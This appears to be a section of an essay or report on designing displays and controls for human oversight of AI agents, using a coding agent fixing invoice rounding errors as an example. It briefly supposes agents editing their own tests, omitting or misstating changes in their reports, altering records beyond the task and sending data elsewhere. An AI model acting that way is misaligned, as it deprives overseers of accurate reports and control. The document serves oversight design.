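Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together as a diff, so that the person makes one careful judgement instead of many hasty ones. People could record their own view before seeing the agent's. Employers could plant known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention, schedule breaks, and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They warn that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse.

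Mitchell and colleagues reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks people to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They partly accept the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but say no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work. An account of effective oversight cited by Faas and colleagues supports this. On this account, overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to know when to do so, self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly. A display can help a lot with power and knowledge, but only a little with self-control and motivation.

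Reviewing changes in batches also has a drawback, because the agent acts before anyone checks. That is fine if the agent edits a separate copy of some code, but not if it sends payments. To decide what to batch, a designer needs to know which actions people can reverse, and that depends on the work domain.

### An abstraction hierarchy for a coding task

In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) proposed applying ecological interface design to generative AI. They wrote mainly about Copilot, a tool that suggests code as programmers type, and argued that such tools turn programmers from writers into reviewers. They wanted the interface to show which sources a suggestion drew on and how it would affect code elsewhere. The interface could also offer suggestions at several levels, from a rough outline to finished code.

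They did not build or test such an interface or work out an abstraction hierarchy for programming. They also recommend that AI tools match users' mental models and preferences. Vicente and Rasmussen would start from the work domain instead, because a user's mental model may be wrong.

The following hierarchy is only an illustration. Suppose an online shop's invoices are sometimes off by a cent because of a rounding error. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the error without changing any invoice the shop has already sent. The agent has $20 to spend on computing and works on its own copy of the code.

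| Level | In this task | What the display could show |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | New invoices are correct and old ones stay the same. | 498 of 500 sample invoices are correct, and no old invoice has changed. |
| Permissions and budget | The agent may edit the billing code, read the customer database and spend $20. | The agent can read the database but not write to it. It has spent $12 and has $8 left. |
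| Processes | Find the cause, change the code and test it. | The agent has changed the code and is now testing it. |
| Tools | Code editor, command line, test program and database connection. | The test program has been running for two minutes. |
| Files | Billing code, tests, settings and invoice records. | Three files differ from the starting version. |

An ordinary log mostly covers the tools, with some text about the processes. Here, the developer could start from the two incorrect sample invoices and follow the links down to the code that calculates them, or start from a changed settings file and look for a process that needed the change. If no process needed it, the agent may have gone beyond its task.

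The agent is not in the table because, as in Amelink's analysis, it is outside the work domain. The display therefore has to show the agent's goal separately. An agent that understood the task as "make all the totals correct" might try to change the old invoices, so the display should show the agent's version of the task next to the developer's original request.

### What takes the place of physical law

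An invoice program isn't governed by a conservation law, and much of the task is intent-driven, meaning that people's purposes determine what counts as success. But software still has some firm constraints. The money spent and the money left must add up to the budget. The starting version of the code plus all the recorded changes must equal the current version. If the database accepts changes only from accounts with write permission, an agent without that permission can't alter an invoice.

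An instruction is a much weaker constraint than a missing permission. If the agent's account has permission to write to the database, altering old invoices is an affordance for the agent in Gibson's sense, even if the developer has told it not to alter them. A display should therefore show what the agent can do separately from what it has been told to do. A developer who sees "can change 40,000 invoices" next to a task that doesn't require changing any might remove the permission before the agent starts.

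Tests are less reliable than access controls. A failed test usually means something is wrong, but a passing test shows only that the code handles the cases the test's author thought of. The agent may also have edited the test. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests. The display could mark every test the agent has changed, so the developer knows which results to distrust.

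Some questions have no rule to settle them. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this differed on whether to use the average, the maximum or the weekend price. Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted as they saw results. In such cases, the best a display can do is show the agent's assumption and make it easy to change. Participants in the later studies liked the list of assumptions for this reason.

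### The agent's account and the state of the work

These constraints let a display reveal a mistake that the agent hasn't reported. If the agent reports changing two files and the version-control system lists three, one change is unaccounted for, like the missing water in the leaking reservoir. The developer can spot the discrepancy without having foreseen why the agent would change a third file.

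An agent's account of its work can't show by itself what it did, because a language model writes that account the same way it writes the rest of its text, and may leave something out or get it wrong. In Liang and colleagues' study, one participant asked for a large latte. The agent stated in its reasoning that it had added a large one, but the cart contained a medium. Comparing the reasoning with the summary would not have exposed the mistake if both repeated it, but the cart provided an independent check, like a separate outflow meter on a tank.

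Zhao and colleagues tried automating this kind of check. A second language model, called the manager, broke a task into criteria and looked for evidence in the agent's transcript and files. The agents had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient's records. Across 50 runs with one fairly small model, a single audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78%. That model had probably been trying to save files where the sandbox blocked it, so some files did not exist until the manager identified them as missing. The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so the result is good evidence that inspecting files can find missing work, but not that it can find incorrect work.

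Files don't show everything an agent has done. A customer list looks the same after an agent has copied it and sent it elsewhere, so the display also needs a record of what the agent has read and transmitted. This record should come from a system that the agent can't edit, because otherwise it is only another version of the agent's account. Files also don't show why the agent changed them. A developer needs to see both the agent's explanation and the measured state of the files, displayed differently so that nobody mistakes one for the other.

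### Displays that both people and agents read

People and agents may also see different things on the same screen. A web agent typically works from screenshots and an *accessibility tree*, a text outline of the page's buttons and labels. In Liang and colleagues' study, some agents offered users only a few menu items, partly because the agents could see only the part of the page on the screen. Only one participant worked out why. The debugging view showed what the agent had received, but six participants found it hard to interpret, and one mistook the accessibility tree for the agent's reasoning. Shading the parts of the page that the agent hasn't seen would probably be clearer than showing the agent's raw input.

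Seven of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed kept text files of decisions and results, which they read themselves and gave to the next agent as background. ParallelPilot saves each session as a full record, a medium-length account and a brief summary, so a developer can start with the summary and read the longer versions if something seems wrong.

A shared document keeps the developer and the agent working from the same information, but it can give both the same false belief. If one agent writes that the tests passed when they didn't, the next agent may build on the error, and the developer may see two accounts that agree. The document could link such statements to the test program's output, which the developer and the agent could both check.

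### Controls that still work

A person who spots a problem needs to know what they can still do about it. The 737 MAX crews had switches that stopped MCAS, but no instrument showed that these would soon not be enough. Controls for AI agents have similar limits:

| Control | When it works | What the display should show |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Before the next step starts. A command that is already running may continue. | The next step, and how long remains to stop it |
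| Undo | While an earlier version exists. It can't recall an email. | Which completed steps are reversible, and how |
| Edit the plan | Before the agent reaches the step in question | The remaining steps, and any finished work the edit would affect |
| Revoke access | Before the agent uses it. It can't retrieve data the agent has already sent. | What each permission allows, and when the agent last used it |

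Liang and colleagues' tool could highlight the agent's next action for five seconds before carrying it out. This gives an attentive person time to press "pause", but waiting five seconds before every click would make a long task tedious. A designer could save the delay for actions that people can't reverse, and let the agent edit its own copy of the code without waiting.

Pausing can also cause trouble. Suppose the developer later lets the agent convert 1,200 customer records to a new format, and pauses it after 300. The database now contains two formats, and the shop's software may not be able to read both. Feng and colleagues point out that designers must decide whether an interrupted agent should stop at once or finish its current step, and how to return safely to an earlier state. The display could show "300 of 1,200 converted" and let the developer finish the job or restore the backup.

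People also want to redirect an agent without starting over. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants wanted to go back to the step where an error occurred, change it and let the agent continue from there. When the agent asked for approval, some wanted to suggest an alternative rather than only accept or reject the action. Such controls might have helped the ParallelPilot users, who knew when an agent needed their attention but had to type instructions into its terminal.

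Each control should change when its effect changes. If an agent has edited a file and emailed a customer, a button labelled "undo all" is a false affordance, because it can restore the file but not recall the message. If the label is instead "Restore file (email already sent)", the person can see what the button will do and that they may need to write to the customer themselves.
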